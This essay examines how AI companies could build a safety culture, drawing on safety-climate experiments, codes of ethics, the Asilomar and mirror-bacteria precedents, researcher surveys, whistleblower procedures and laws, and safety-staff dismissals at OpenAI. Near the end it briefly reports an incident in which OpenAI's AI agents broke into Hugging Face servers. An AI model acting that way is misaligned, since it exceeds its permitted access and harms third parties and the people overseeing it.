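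- Senior managers visited workplaces and talked with one to three members of each team about health and safety for 30 to 60 minutes.
- Supervisors attended a three-hour training session on setting an example, motivating staff and showing concern for them.
- Team members anonymously rated and discussed six statements online, then went through the results at a meeting that their supervisor led.

Four of the five organisations let the researchers assign teams at random, and in the fifth, supervisors said whether they were interested. Of 1,323 employees, 520 completed surveys before and after the programme, 258 in the programme group and 262 in the control group.

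The effects were small. Average climate scores rose from 3.41 to 3.46 in the programme and fell from 3.36 to 3.28 in the control group, a difference of 0.13 on a five-point scale, more than half of which came from the control group's decline. Staff in the programme thought senior managers gave safety more priority, and they became more willing to volunteer for safety activities. But they did not report following safety rules more closely, and Bronkhorst and colleagues found no effect on their motivation to work safely, which is probably the study's closest measure of commitment.

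Supervisors' perceived commitment did not improve significantly either, although they had received nine hours of training. Bronkhorst and colleagues suggest that the final survey, two months after the last session, came too soon. But Zohar and Polachek saw a clear change after a similar interval, so the content of the intervention may matter more than the timing of the survey. The training covered general skills, whereas the graphs at the metal plant showed each supervisor what their own workers had heard.

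Organisations also seem to have carried out the programme unevenly. Staff gave an average of 2.82 out of 5 to statements that it had changed working procedures, and 3.23 to statements that their supervisor had supported it. The first average is below the midpoint of 3, so staff on balance doubted that much about their work had changed. Those who rated their supervisor as more supportive reported a better climate after the programme, even allowing for their earlier scores. They gave both ratings in the same survey, though, so a general liking for the supervisor could explain part of the link.

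Another weakness is that the researchers assigned whole teams to the programme but analysed individuals, because members of the same team agreed too little for a team climate to be calculated. This can make results look more certain than they are.

### What kind of leader helps

Researchers often contrast transactional leaders, who monitor work and reward or correct it, with transformational leaders, who inspire people through a vision and their own example. Two meta-analyses differ on which style is more strongly correlated with a good safety climate. He et al. found a correlation of .67 for transactional leadership and .44 for transformational leadership. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee*, found .49 for transactional and .53 for transformational. They also found that transformational leadership was more strongly linked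 to safety participation (.46 against .35), meaning voluntary help such as suggesting improvements or warning a colleague.

A company shouldn't choose its managers based on either ranking. The figure of .67 comes from six studies, and researchers differ on which behaviours belong to which style. A manager can easily use both styles, for instance by asking about the six failures every day and explaining why they might matter. The evidence against passive leaders, who stay out of safety until something goes wrong and then punish people, is more useful. Zhao and colleagues found that their teams tended to have a worse climate (−.24).

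He et al. covered 136 studies and looked at much more than leadership. Climate was most closely related to how well people got on with their supervisor (.73) and their teammates (.68). It was less closely related to personality traits such as conscientiousness (.23), which suggests that a company can't solve the problem just by hiring careful people. But most of these studies measured everything at a single point in time, so He et al. draw no conclusions about cause and effect, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

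### Promotion and pay

Better conversations will soon look insincere if the company keeps promoting whoever ships fastest. Microsoft changed its incentives after facing criticism over a series of security breaches. According to its *Security above all else* (2024), part of the senior leadership team's pay would depend on progress towards security milestones. HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024) reported that cybersecurity would count for one-third of each senior leader's individual performance evaluation from July 2024. The board's compensation committee would assess this, taking into account the opinion of an independent third party, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*.

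The one-third applies only to the part of the bonus that depends on individual performance, so security's share of the whole bonus may be smaller. If that part were 30% of the bonus, security would determine 10% of the total. Microsoft also made security a priority in every employee's performance review, but GeekWire reported that the company would not say how much this could affect pay. The reports describe the policy but include no comparison group, so they can't show whether it made the products more secure.

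A bonus for having few incidents would be as easy to game as one for good survey scores, so AI companies would do better to reward how managers handle conflicts between safety and the schedule. Before a promotion, someone from outside the candidate's department could pick two or three cases from the company's log of such conflicts and read how the candidate dealt with them. At least one should be a case where the investigation found nothing wrong. Otherwise managers will learn that a delay helps their career only if the danger turns out to be real, which they can't know when they have to decide.

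### A procedure for a research company

An AI company could combine the more promising parts of these studies as follows:

1. Ask staff what their manager last conveyed about a safety problem. The auditors or outside researchers who run the climate survey should own this step. Over three weeks they would contact engineers at random times and ask how important unexplained test results seemed to the team lead in their last conversation, then ask the same about the launch date. They should also ask for one sentence that the lead said. Zohar and Luria did this in 2003 to check workers' answers, and 92% of the forms were consistent.
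2. Show each team lead the results in private. A facilitator from outside the lead's department should run the session and let the lead set the targets. To protect anonymity in small teams, the facilitator should combine several weeks of answers and keep the quoted sentences back.
3. Inform senior managers, and give them feedback of their own. The chief executive should own this step. Research directors would see a summary for their department, and team leads would answer the same questions about them. Zohar and Polachek recommend extending the method to higher managers, and it matters more at an AI company because a team lead usually can't move a launch date.
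4. Change the criteria for promotion and bonuses. The board's compensation committee should decide those for executives, and the head of personnel should apply matching ones to everybody else, with the safety team reviewing the cases.
5. Measure again after six months and after a year. The auditors should repeat the interviews and the climate survey, and have someone who doesn't know which leads received feedback read a random sample of evaluation reports.

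For the team with six failures, the change might be modest at first. The lead learns that the engineers rated the launch date 2.8 out of 3 and the odd results 1.3, and is surprised, having reminded everyone every week to be careful. Zohar and Polachek expected such general reminders to achieve little, and wanted supervisors to discuss safety and production together. So at the next meeting the lead asks what could explain the six failures, and which launch tasks could wait while two people investigate. If the director refuses to postpone any tasks, that will affect the engineers' view of the team's priorities more than the lead's question did.

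### From factories to frontier research

The basic mechanism would probably work among engineers too, since they can read a manager's reactions as well as welders can. The temptation Zohar and Luria describe is stronger in frontier research, where a team could skip investigations for years without seeing any harm. Feedback on conversations is also practical in a field with few accidents, because a company can collect it every week.

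Better conversations are less certain to lead to safer work. In a factory, everyone knows that earplugs protect workers from loud machinery, so the supervisor only has to get workers to wear them. An AI team may take its six failures very seriously and still investigate the wrong cause. Working safely can also take much more time. If dairy workers would not stop to shut a door, a few conversations are unlikely to persuade executives to delay an announced launch by three weeks.

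Researchers also work more independently than factory staff, and may care more about their colleagues' opinions than their manager's. Bronkhorst and colleagues make a similar point about nurses in self-managing teams, and therefore argue that programmes should include co-workers. At an AI company, this could mean asking engineers about their last conversation with a colleague as well as their last one with the team lead.

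Another reason for caution is that Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of .465 between safety leadership and voluntary participation in high-risk industries such as mining and construction, but only .080 in low-risk ones. If AI offices resemble other offices, leaders may have little influence there. But the low-risk category oddly includes the army, along with samples from unknown industries, and the largest samples dominate the calculation. The paper's abstract also says leadership matters more in developed economies, while its results show the reverse. These problems make the gap between industries a poor basis for predicting what would happen in an AI company, though it is a good reason to run a trial in one.

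Such a trial could follow the design from the metal plant, with a better test of behaviour. Researchers would randomly choose which team leads receive feedback, then plant an ambiguous fault in each team's test data, such as a handful of failures with no obvious cause. Reviewers who did not know which leads had received feedback would check whether each team investigated the fault and reported it fully. The company would have to warn staff that some tests during the year would contain planted faults, and remove each fault before any real launch decision. Researchers should also record working hours and delays, including time spent on false alarms, to measure how much extra work and delay caution causes.

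The trial would need more teams than the metal plant had. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² teams for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between team averages. With 13 teams per group, d is about 1.1, so the trial would often miss a moderate effect. Detecting half a standard deviation would take about 64 teams per group, or 768 people in all if each team has six members. Measuring every team beforehand would reduce the number somewhat, and several companies could pool their teams. Assigning whole departments to each group would keep leads from sharing information across groups, but it would require still more people because teams in the same department tend to resemble each other.

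## Building norms among researchers and engineers

A feedback programme for team leads changes one company, and an engineer who leaves it for a rival may find that nobody there asks about unexplained failures. Professional norms can reach both companies, because their researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and care about their reputation with the same people. A profession has several tools for shaping these norms:

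| Tool | How it is supposed to change conduct | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Tells members what colleagues expect, and gives them grounds to refuse an order | Members approve of it and never consult it |
| Training | Helps people notice a risk and think through its consequences | They notice the risk but can't delay the launch |
| Publication and funding conditions | Make researchers deal with risks before they get a grant or a place at a conference | Researchers paste in a standard paragraph |
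| Respected messengers | Researchers listen to people whose technical work they admire | The messenger profits from the advice or doesn't follow it |
| Stigma | Makes a reckless project bad for a researcher's reputation | People who mind disapproval leave, and the rest keep quiet about their work |

Conditions on publication and funding work only when researchers need something from the body that sets them. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, told authors in 2020 to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, and replaced it with a checklist a year later. A frontier AI company that keeps its most important results secret can ignore both. Specialist safety funders have limited reach too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 954 in 2026. The safety organisations and funders it tracked supported 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but only 150 of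 the 954 in 2026. The growth suggests welcome interest in the subject, but these organisations and funders could set terms for less than a sixth of the 2026 papers. An author also gives up little by writing a safety paper, so the count is a poor guide to commitment.

### A test of a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The society says the code should be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

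Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each briefly describing a dilemma, in random order, and for each picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The topics included user data, code quality, honesty to customers and the duty to report a problem. In one vignette, based on a legal dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber, the developer could download data to a personal drive to work on at home or stay late at the office.

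The code made no detectable difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. McNamara and colleagues tracked whether students had opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page describing the company. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the results.

This result suggests that circulating a code is not enough, but it is far from showing that codes are useless. Both groups had heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. If the reminder made people more careful, the comparison would hide that part of the code's effect.

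The experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect. By a common rule of thumb, groups of 49 and 56 professionals give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. For the students, the difference would have to be about 35 points. The widest gap among professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the first option. With 22 comparisons, one gap of that size could easily be due to chance. On the Waymo vignette, 84% of professionals in both groups chose to stay late, so there was little room for the code to increase that share.

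More importantly, the participants were only describing what they would do, with no deadline and nobody to disappoint. A code is useful partly because other people know it too. Suppose a manager asks an engineer to relabel three of her six failed trials as "ambiguous". If she can point to a rule that the whole team accepts, the objection is no longer hers alone, and the manager may back down. A person filling in a questionnaire alone has no manager to persuade, so the study could not detect this effect. Real pressure might equally wipe out the good intentions that a code inspires, in which case the study overestimated the benefit of codes.

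Earlier research, mostly on business decisions, had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect, including the one they adapted. No one seems to have published a repeat of their experiment with AI researchers.

McNamara and colleagues did find one encouraging result. Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official inspections and cut emissions only during them. Asked afterwards whether the vignettes reminded them of any news stories, nineteen students mentioned the scandal. None of them had said they would write the test-evading software, and they were significantly less willing to do so than the other students (p = .013). The researchers suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw how their own choices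 resemble notorious ones.

The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the code, but not who knew about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who knew about it may already have cared more about ethics, or may have recognised the story and known which answer was respectable. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers could not check the finding among people with jobs. According to the paper, Volkswagen's own engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities, so they evidently recognised the wrongdoing and still did not report it.

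### Training researchers

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a critique of published guidelines, cites this null result and adds that engineers are neither systematically taught about ethics nor given the power to raise concerns. A course can provide the teaching but can't give engineers that power.

The evidence on ethics courses is mostly about what people say after taking them. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes ethics teaching in a doctoral programme at Oxford and presents the reflections of two second-year students. The account is useful for designing a course, but reflections volunteered by two students can't show that the teaching works.

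*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) studied groups of three that role-played and discussed ethical problems in technology design, with AI agents taking part. Participants' questionnaire scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. Effects this large after some guided discussion are suspect. The analysis compared the same people before and after, and someone who has just spent a session on ethics knows which answers are expected on the second questionnaire. One participant said that merely having the chance to discuss ethics raised their awareness, which is plausible, but the questionnaire measures nothing more than that.

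A better trial would train a random half of a company's new engineers and, three months later, check everyone's evaluation reports for missing failures.

Trainees also learn from their research supervisors, who can quickly undo what a course taught. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers about doing research with human subjects, and many reported tension with their mentors, institutions or sectors. The study concerns research methods, not caution, but a doctoral student who struggles to get an unfamiliar method past her supervisor will probably not find it easier to propose withholding a result.

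### How biologists limited their own research

Biology offers better evidence that researchers can restrain one another. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted treatment. Objections from colleagues had already led the biochemist Paul Berg to put off an experiment that would have placed DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria.

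In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Among them were the inventors of the technique, who had the most to gain from going ahead. The signatories could not enforce the pause, but as far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere kept to it.

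About 140 people, mostly biologists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The group advised against doing the most dangerous experiments at all. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded, so a university that broke them risked losing its grants.

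The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH later relaxed its rules. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can stop their own work, but it provides little evidence about whether stopping averted a disaster. The organisers also kept biological weapons and wider social questions off the agenda, and hardly involved the public. In 1976, alarmed by plans for a laboratory at Harvard, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments.

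The second case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. Proteins and DNA can each exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might not recognise it either.

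In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should make them unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They thought the technology was at least a decade away. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to make a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

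Others took up the warning within months. In February 2025, participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary called for mirror life not to be created. Scientists discussed it at conferences in Paris and Manchester that year, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Scientists agree much less about where research towards mirror life should stop. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some chemists want to make them cheaply by building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, but that would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

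### Why restraint was easier in biology

Circumstances made restraint easier for both groups of biologists. In 1974 only a limited number of laboratories could do the experiments, and their scientists mostly knew one another. Many depended on the same public funders. The letter named the experiments to avoid clearly enough that researchers could tell whether they were about to do one. The pause lasted only about seven months and did not affect most of biology. Giving up mirror bacteria is an even smaller sacrifice, since nobody was close to selling them.

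Frontier AI has few developers, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, but it has hardly any of the other conditions that helped Berg and his fellow recombinant DNA researchers set safety norms. Private investors fund the work and expect a return, so no equivalent of the NIH can withhold a grant. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions need to act early, before company scientists dominate a field, and by that standard AI researchers have left it late.

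AI also has no obvious place to draw the line. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the views of 25 researchers on AI systems that take over AI research and could then improve themselves. Twenty of them named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was divided about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One of them, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger it is meant to prevent. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a company might pass it harmlessly or become dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well, but nobody can say exactly when it begins.

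Mirror life research has a milder form of the same problem, as the argument about ribosomes shows, but its researchers could at least agree on the end point first and leave the intermediate steps for later. AI researchers might do something similar by adopting a narrower norm about conduct, such as never leaving a failed trial out of a safety report. They could tell whether they had broken that norm without a theory of self-improvement.

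### What AI researchers think and discuss

The interviews also show that companies and universities treat discussion of these risks very differently. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed seven current and four former researchers at frontier AI companies, nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. Every participant at a frontier company had thought seriously about automated AI research and reported regular discussions of it at work. One said leaders raised such worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them.

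Academics described the opposite. One said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that academics show competence by criticising. Participants also pointed to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. A company researcher thought that academics would avoid the topic for fear of losing funding. Some of the gap may exist because believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for frontier companies. Sceptics added that companies have reasons to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

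Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and the selection was not random, so the interviews can't give reliable proportions. They are more useful for understanding why a message that sounds responsible in one place sounds foolish in another. They also aren't evidence that the companies are more careful, since a team can discuss the end of the world and still launch on schedule.

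Academics' reluctance to speculate about future AI may be fading. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher's account of an October 2026 event, describes academics as still wary of speculation, but notes that researchers can now hardly name a concrete task they are sure AI won't manage soon. Some expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, and "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

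Surveys cover far more people in less depth. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and again found broad support for giving this research more priority.

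A larger survey is less encouraging for anyone worried about catastrophe. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 10.6% of respondents named malicious use and 8.8% named misinformation. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4.0% named alignment and control, which means keeping AI in line with human values and under human control.

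The two sets of results are compatible. The open question allowed only one answer, so a researcher could name fake news as their biggest worry and still want much more safety research. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize Grace and colleagues' survey for asking researchers the probability of human extinction, which they think treats researchers as prophets and conceals how uncertain they are. That is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but it doesn't obviously apply to a question about research priorities.

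Two-thirds of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts, which is the survey's most useful finding for norm-building. However, nearly a quarter of the answers about the greatest worry concerned what users do with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see signs of a moral division of labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. Researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much.

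The analysis included about 4% of the people emailed, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey may not represent staff at frontier companies well. It is also more than two years old. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which over half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the two surveys can't be used to measure how far opinion has moved.

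### Choosing the messenger and the message

Someone who wants to build a safety norm among AI developers could start by asking them to report every failed trial and to explain any unexpected dangerous result before launch. This fits what most researchers already believe about responsibility and doesn't require them to agree about the risk of extinction.

The messenger should be someone whose technical work the audience respects and who will also have to give something up. Berg and Adamala both gave up experiments of their own before asking others to. An ethicist or a government official might make the same argument better and still persuade fewer engineers. Company heads have authority, but their motives are harder to read. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts how Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier capabilities. Amodei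 also promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to the same step. Giving outsiders access is inconvenient, so the promise makes Amodei's statement somewhat more credible. A cynic at a smaller company will still notice that a general slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. For the norm about failed trials, a well-known evaluation researcher who has published an embarrassing result of her own would probably be more convincing.

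On framing, a survey experiment by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, offers a hint. In May 2024 they asked AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company in ten years' time and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. A random third learned nothing more, a third learned that safeguards were in place to make painful experiences less likely, and a third learned that there were none. They rated their support for the project from −2 to 2:

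| What researchers learned | Average support | Supported the project | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.52 | 54% | 20% |
| Safeguards in place | 0.54 | 56% | 18% |
| No safeguards in place | −0.60 | 22% | 56% |

Hearing that the project had safeguards made almost no difference to researchers' support, but hearing that it had none turned majority support into majority opposition. Researchers may have assumed that a serious company would take precautions. If so, a message should name the missing precaution ("this model is going out with six unexplained failures") instead of praising safety in general. The scenario differs greatly from a launch decision, since the safeguards protected the AI rather than the public, and opposing an imaginary project has no consequences for the respondent. The idea would need testing in a scenario closer to a real launch.

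The message should also depend on the audience. At a university, it should start from failures that have already happened, because academics may dismiss a talk about runaway self-improvement before they hear the practical request. People at a frontier company are already familiar with the large risks, and it is harder to connect those risks with what they are working on that week.

A norm is most likely to provoke resistance when it looks like outsiders' contempt for the field, or like the first step towards banning it. The biologists' experience suggests some ways to lower that risk:

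- Let working engineers draft the rule, including a few who think the worry is exaggerated. They will find the cases where it is unworkable, and will have less reason to fight it later.
- Say what remains allowed. The warning about mirror bacteria did not condemn mirror-molecule drugs, and the argument grew sharper once people discussed restricting the tools for making them.
- Give any pause an end date or a meeting that will review it, as the 1974 letter did.
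- Aim disapproval at the act. "We don't leave out failed trials" gives a colleague an easy way to comply, whereas calling her company evil invites her to defend it.

The message should also avoid complaining that everybody hides failures, since the signs at Petrified Forest suggest that such complaints can make the habit seem normal. If several respected teams already report every failed trial, the messenger should say so. Otherwise, it is better to say only what people ought to do.

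A conference could easily compare different versions of the message. It could randomly assign researchers submitting safety evaluations to receive a request from either a respected evaluator or the organisers, asking them to include their raw test logs with their papers. Reviewers could then count how many failed trials were missing from each paper. The study would be small, but it would measure how researchers behave when they have something to lose.

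## Protecting people who raise concerns or refuse

A norm against omitting failed trials does little to help an engineer who would lose her job for invoking it. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, a legal threat or any other harm that someone suffers for raising a concern. A company can't rule it out by announcing an open-door policy. It has to decide in advance who responds to a concern, how quickly, and who takes over if the response is poor. Otherwise an engineer with six unexplained failures has to work this out a week before launch, when the only person she knows to ask may be the one who most wants to launch.

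### A procedure with names and deadlines

For the six failures, a working procedure could run like this:

1. Use a channel that everyone knows. The company gives staff and contractors one form for safety concerns, with the option of staying anonymous. The engineer attaches the six transcripts and asks for three weeks to find the cause.
2. Get a reply from a named person. The head of evaluations, or a named deputy, confirms within one working day that they have read the concern and will answer it.
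3. Get a written answer by a deadline. The engineer receives a decision with reasons within five working days, or two working days before the launch decision if that is sooner. If no answer comes, the launch waits.
4. Escalate outside the line of management that wants to ship. If she disagrees with the answer, a safety officer who doesn't report to the head of research or product appoints three reviewers, one of them from a list she proposes. The reviewers can postpone the launch.
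5. Go to the board or the regulator. She can write to the chair of the board's safety committee at any stage, and to a public authority without telling anyone at the company.
6. Check for retaliation. After three, six and twelve months, the internal auditors compare her pay, rating and projects with those of similar colleagues, and ask her privately how she has been treated.

The deadline depends on the launch date because a fixed one can easily fall too late. EU whistleblower rules give an organisation seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to say what it has done. California's law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to give monthly updates. Under either timetable, the model could launch long before the engineer received a substantive reply.

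Companies and their critics disagree about where the safety team should sit. When OpenAI moved safety work into its research division, its research chief, Mark Chen, reasoned that this would involve safety staff in decisions about a model from the start. Critics replied, according to The Next Web, that a team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Both points seem right, and they concern different stages of the work. A company can put safety researchers in every project and still have someone outside it review disputed launches.

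The idea of letting the engineer propose a reviewer comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does something similar when its staff formally dispute a technical decision. The commission also lets staff refuse to endorse a document and put their reasons on file. An AI company could do the same. If a manager asks the engineer to sign a report that lists only three of the six failures, she could decline, and her written reasons would go with the report to whoever decides on the launch. The manager could still find another person to sign, so her refusal can affect the decision only if the decision-maker sees her reasons.

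One bad rating proves little when auditors check for retaliation. Suppose a fifth of all staff get a lower rating than the year before, and the auditors look at the eight people who raised concerns. The probability that five or more of the eight would get lower ratings by chance is about 1%, so if that happened, the auditors should examine each case. They still couldn't conclude that managers had retaliated, since people whose work is already going badly may be more likely to clash with a manager over safety.

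Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure like this at an AI company. The best large-scale evidence on internal channels comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. The hotlines may not be the cause, since better-run companies may have both more reports and fewer scandals. But the result undermines the common assumption that few reports are a good sign.

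### Punishing recklessness but not error or dissent

People won't use a reporting channel if they expect to suffer for it. In 1997 the psychologist James Reason described a "just culture", in which an organisation punishes recklessness but not honest error or dissent. David Marx adapted the idea for hospitals in 2001, distinguishing slips, risky habits and conscious disregard of a serious risk. An engineer who forgets to attach a file of failed trials has made a slip, and the company should fix the form. If she skips the transcripts because everyone on the team does, she needs coaching, and the team's deadlines probably need changing. If she deletes the failures knowing what they might mean, the company should discipline her.

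These judgements do not depend on the outcome. An engineer who deletes records of failures deserves discipline even if the model turns out to be harmless. Dissent is not an offence, but sincere concern does not excuse reckless acts such as posting a dangerous model online to prove that it is dangerous.

Danish air traffic control provides the most striking evidence that protecting people who report increases reporting. Controllers used to risk punishment for reporting their own mistakes, and filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001 Denmark made reports confidential and exempted people who filed them from penalties, with exceptions such as sabotage. Controllers filed more than 900 in the first year. However, the new system also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone, and the count doesn't show how many of the extra reports were useful.

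Psychological safety, a related idea from the study of teams, is a shared belief among members that they can admit a mistake, ask a naive question or disagree without being humiliated or punished. Amy Edmondson, who made the concept well known, expected the better-led units in a 1996 study of eight hospital units to make fewer medication errors, but they had more errors on record. An observer who had not seen the error figures also found those units more open, and Edmondson concluded that their staff were more willing to report errors. Eight units is a very small sample, but a meta-analysis of 136 samples by Frazier and colleagues (2017) found that people in psychologically safe teams share more information and learn more from one another. Most of that evidence comes from questionnaires.

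The case for removing punishment rests on a huge change in one country's reports, while the case for psychological safety rests on many weaker correlations. A company should probably work on both, because a kind team lead can make it easy to mention the six failures at a meeting but can't stop an executive from dismissing the engineer who takes them to the board. If either effort works, the number of reports will rise at first. The board should know this in advance, so that nobody mistakes the rise for a decline in safety or rewards managers for reversing it.

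### What the law protects

Legal protection for AI staff has grown since 2024, but much depends on where they work and what their job is.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
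| The EU whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU rules | The company's own channel or the authorities, and in some cases the public |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or people inside the company |

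SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to pass the reports to their directors every quarter. The law makes retaliation easier to prove as well. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

That rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. When Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, federal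 protection designed for AI workers was still a proposal. Older federal laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against a listed company's shareholders.

The largest gap concerns dangers that arise without anyone breaking the law. Suppose the company launches with a failure rate of 3%, below its own limit of 5%, and publishes the true figure. It has probably broken no Californian rule. To rely on SB 53, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the failures reveal a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That standard would be hard to meet when her whole complaint is that nobody knows what the failures mean. She would be in a stronger position if her manager relabelled three of the failures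 and the company published 1.5%, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Other people on the project may have less protection than she does. A product designer who comes across the transcripts by chance isn't responsible for managing such risks, so SB 53 may not cover the designer. The law's list of recipients also doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators.

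The gap is narrower in the EU, at least on paper. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But protection for reports about AI Act breaches is only months old, and an engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

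A company can close most of the gap itself. It can promise in employment contracts not to retaliate against staff who raise any honest safety concern with a manager, the board, a regulator or an approved evaluator, even if the concern reveals no breach of law. A promise in a contract protects employees better than one in a handbook because they can sue over it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge such cases from outside. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Korbak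 was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager.

A week later the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni each give a separate account, because they had done different things.

Korbak posted that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way, and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

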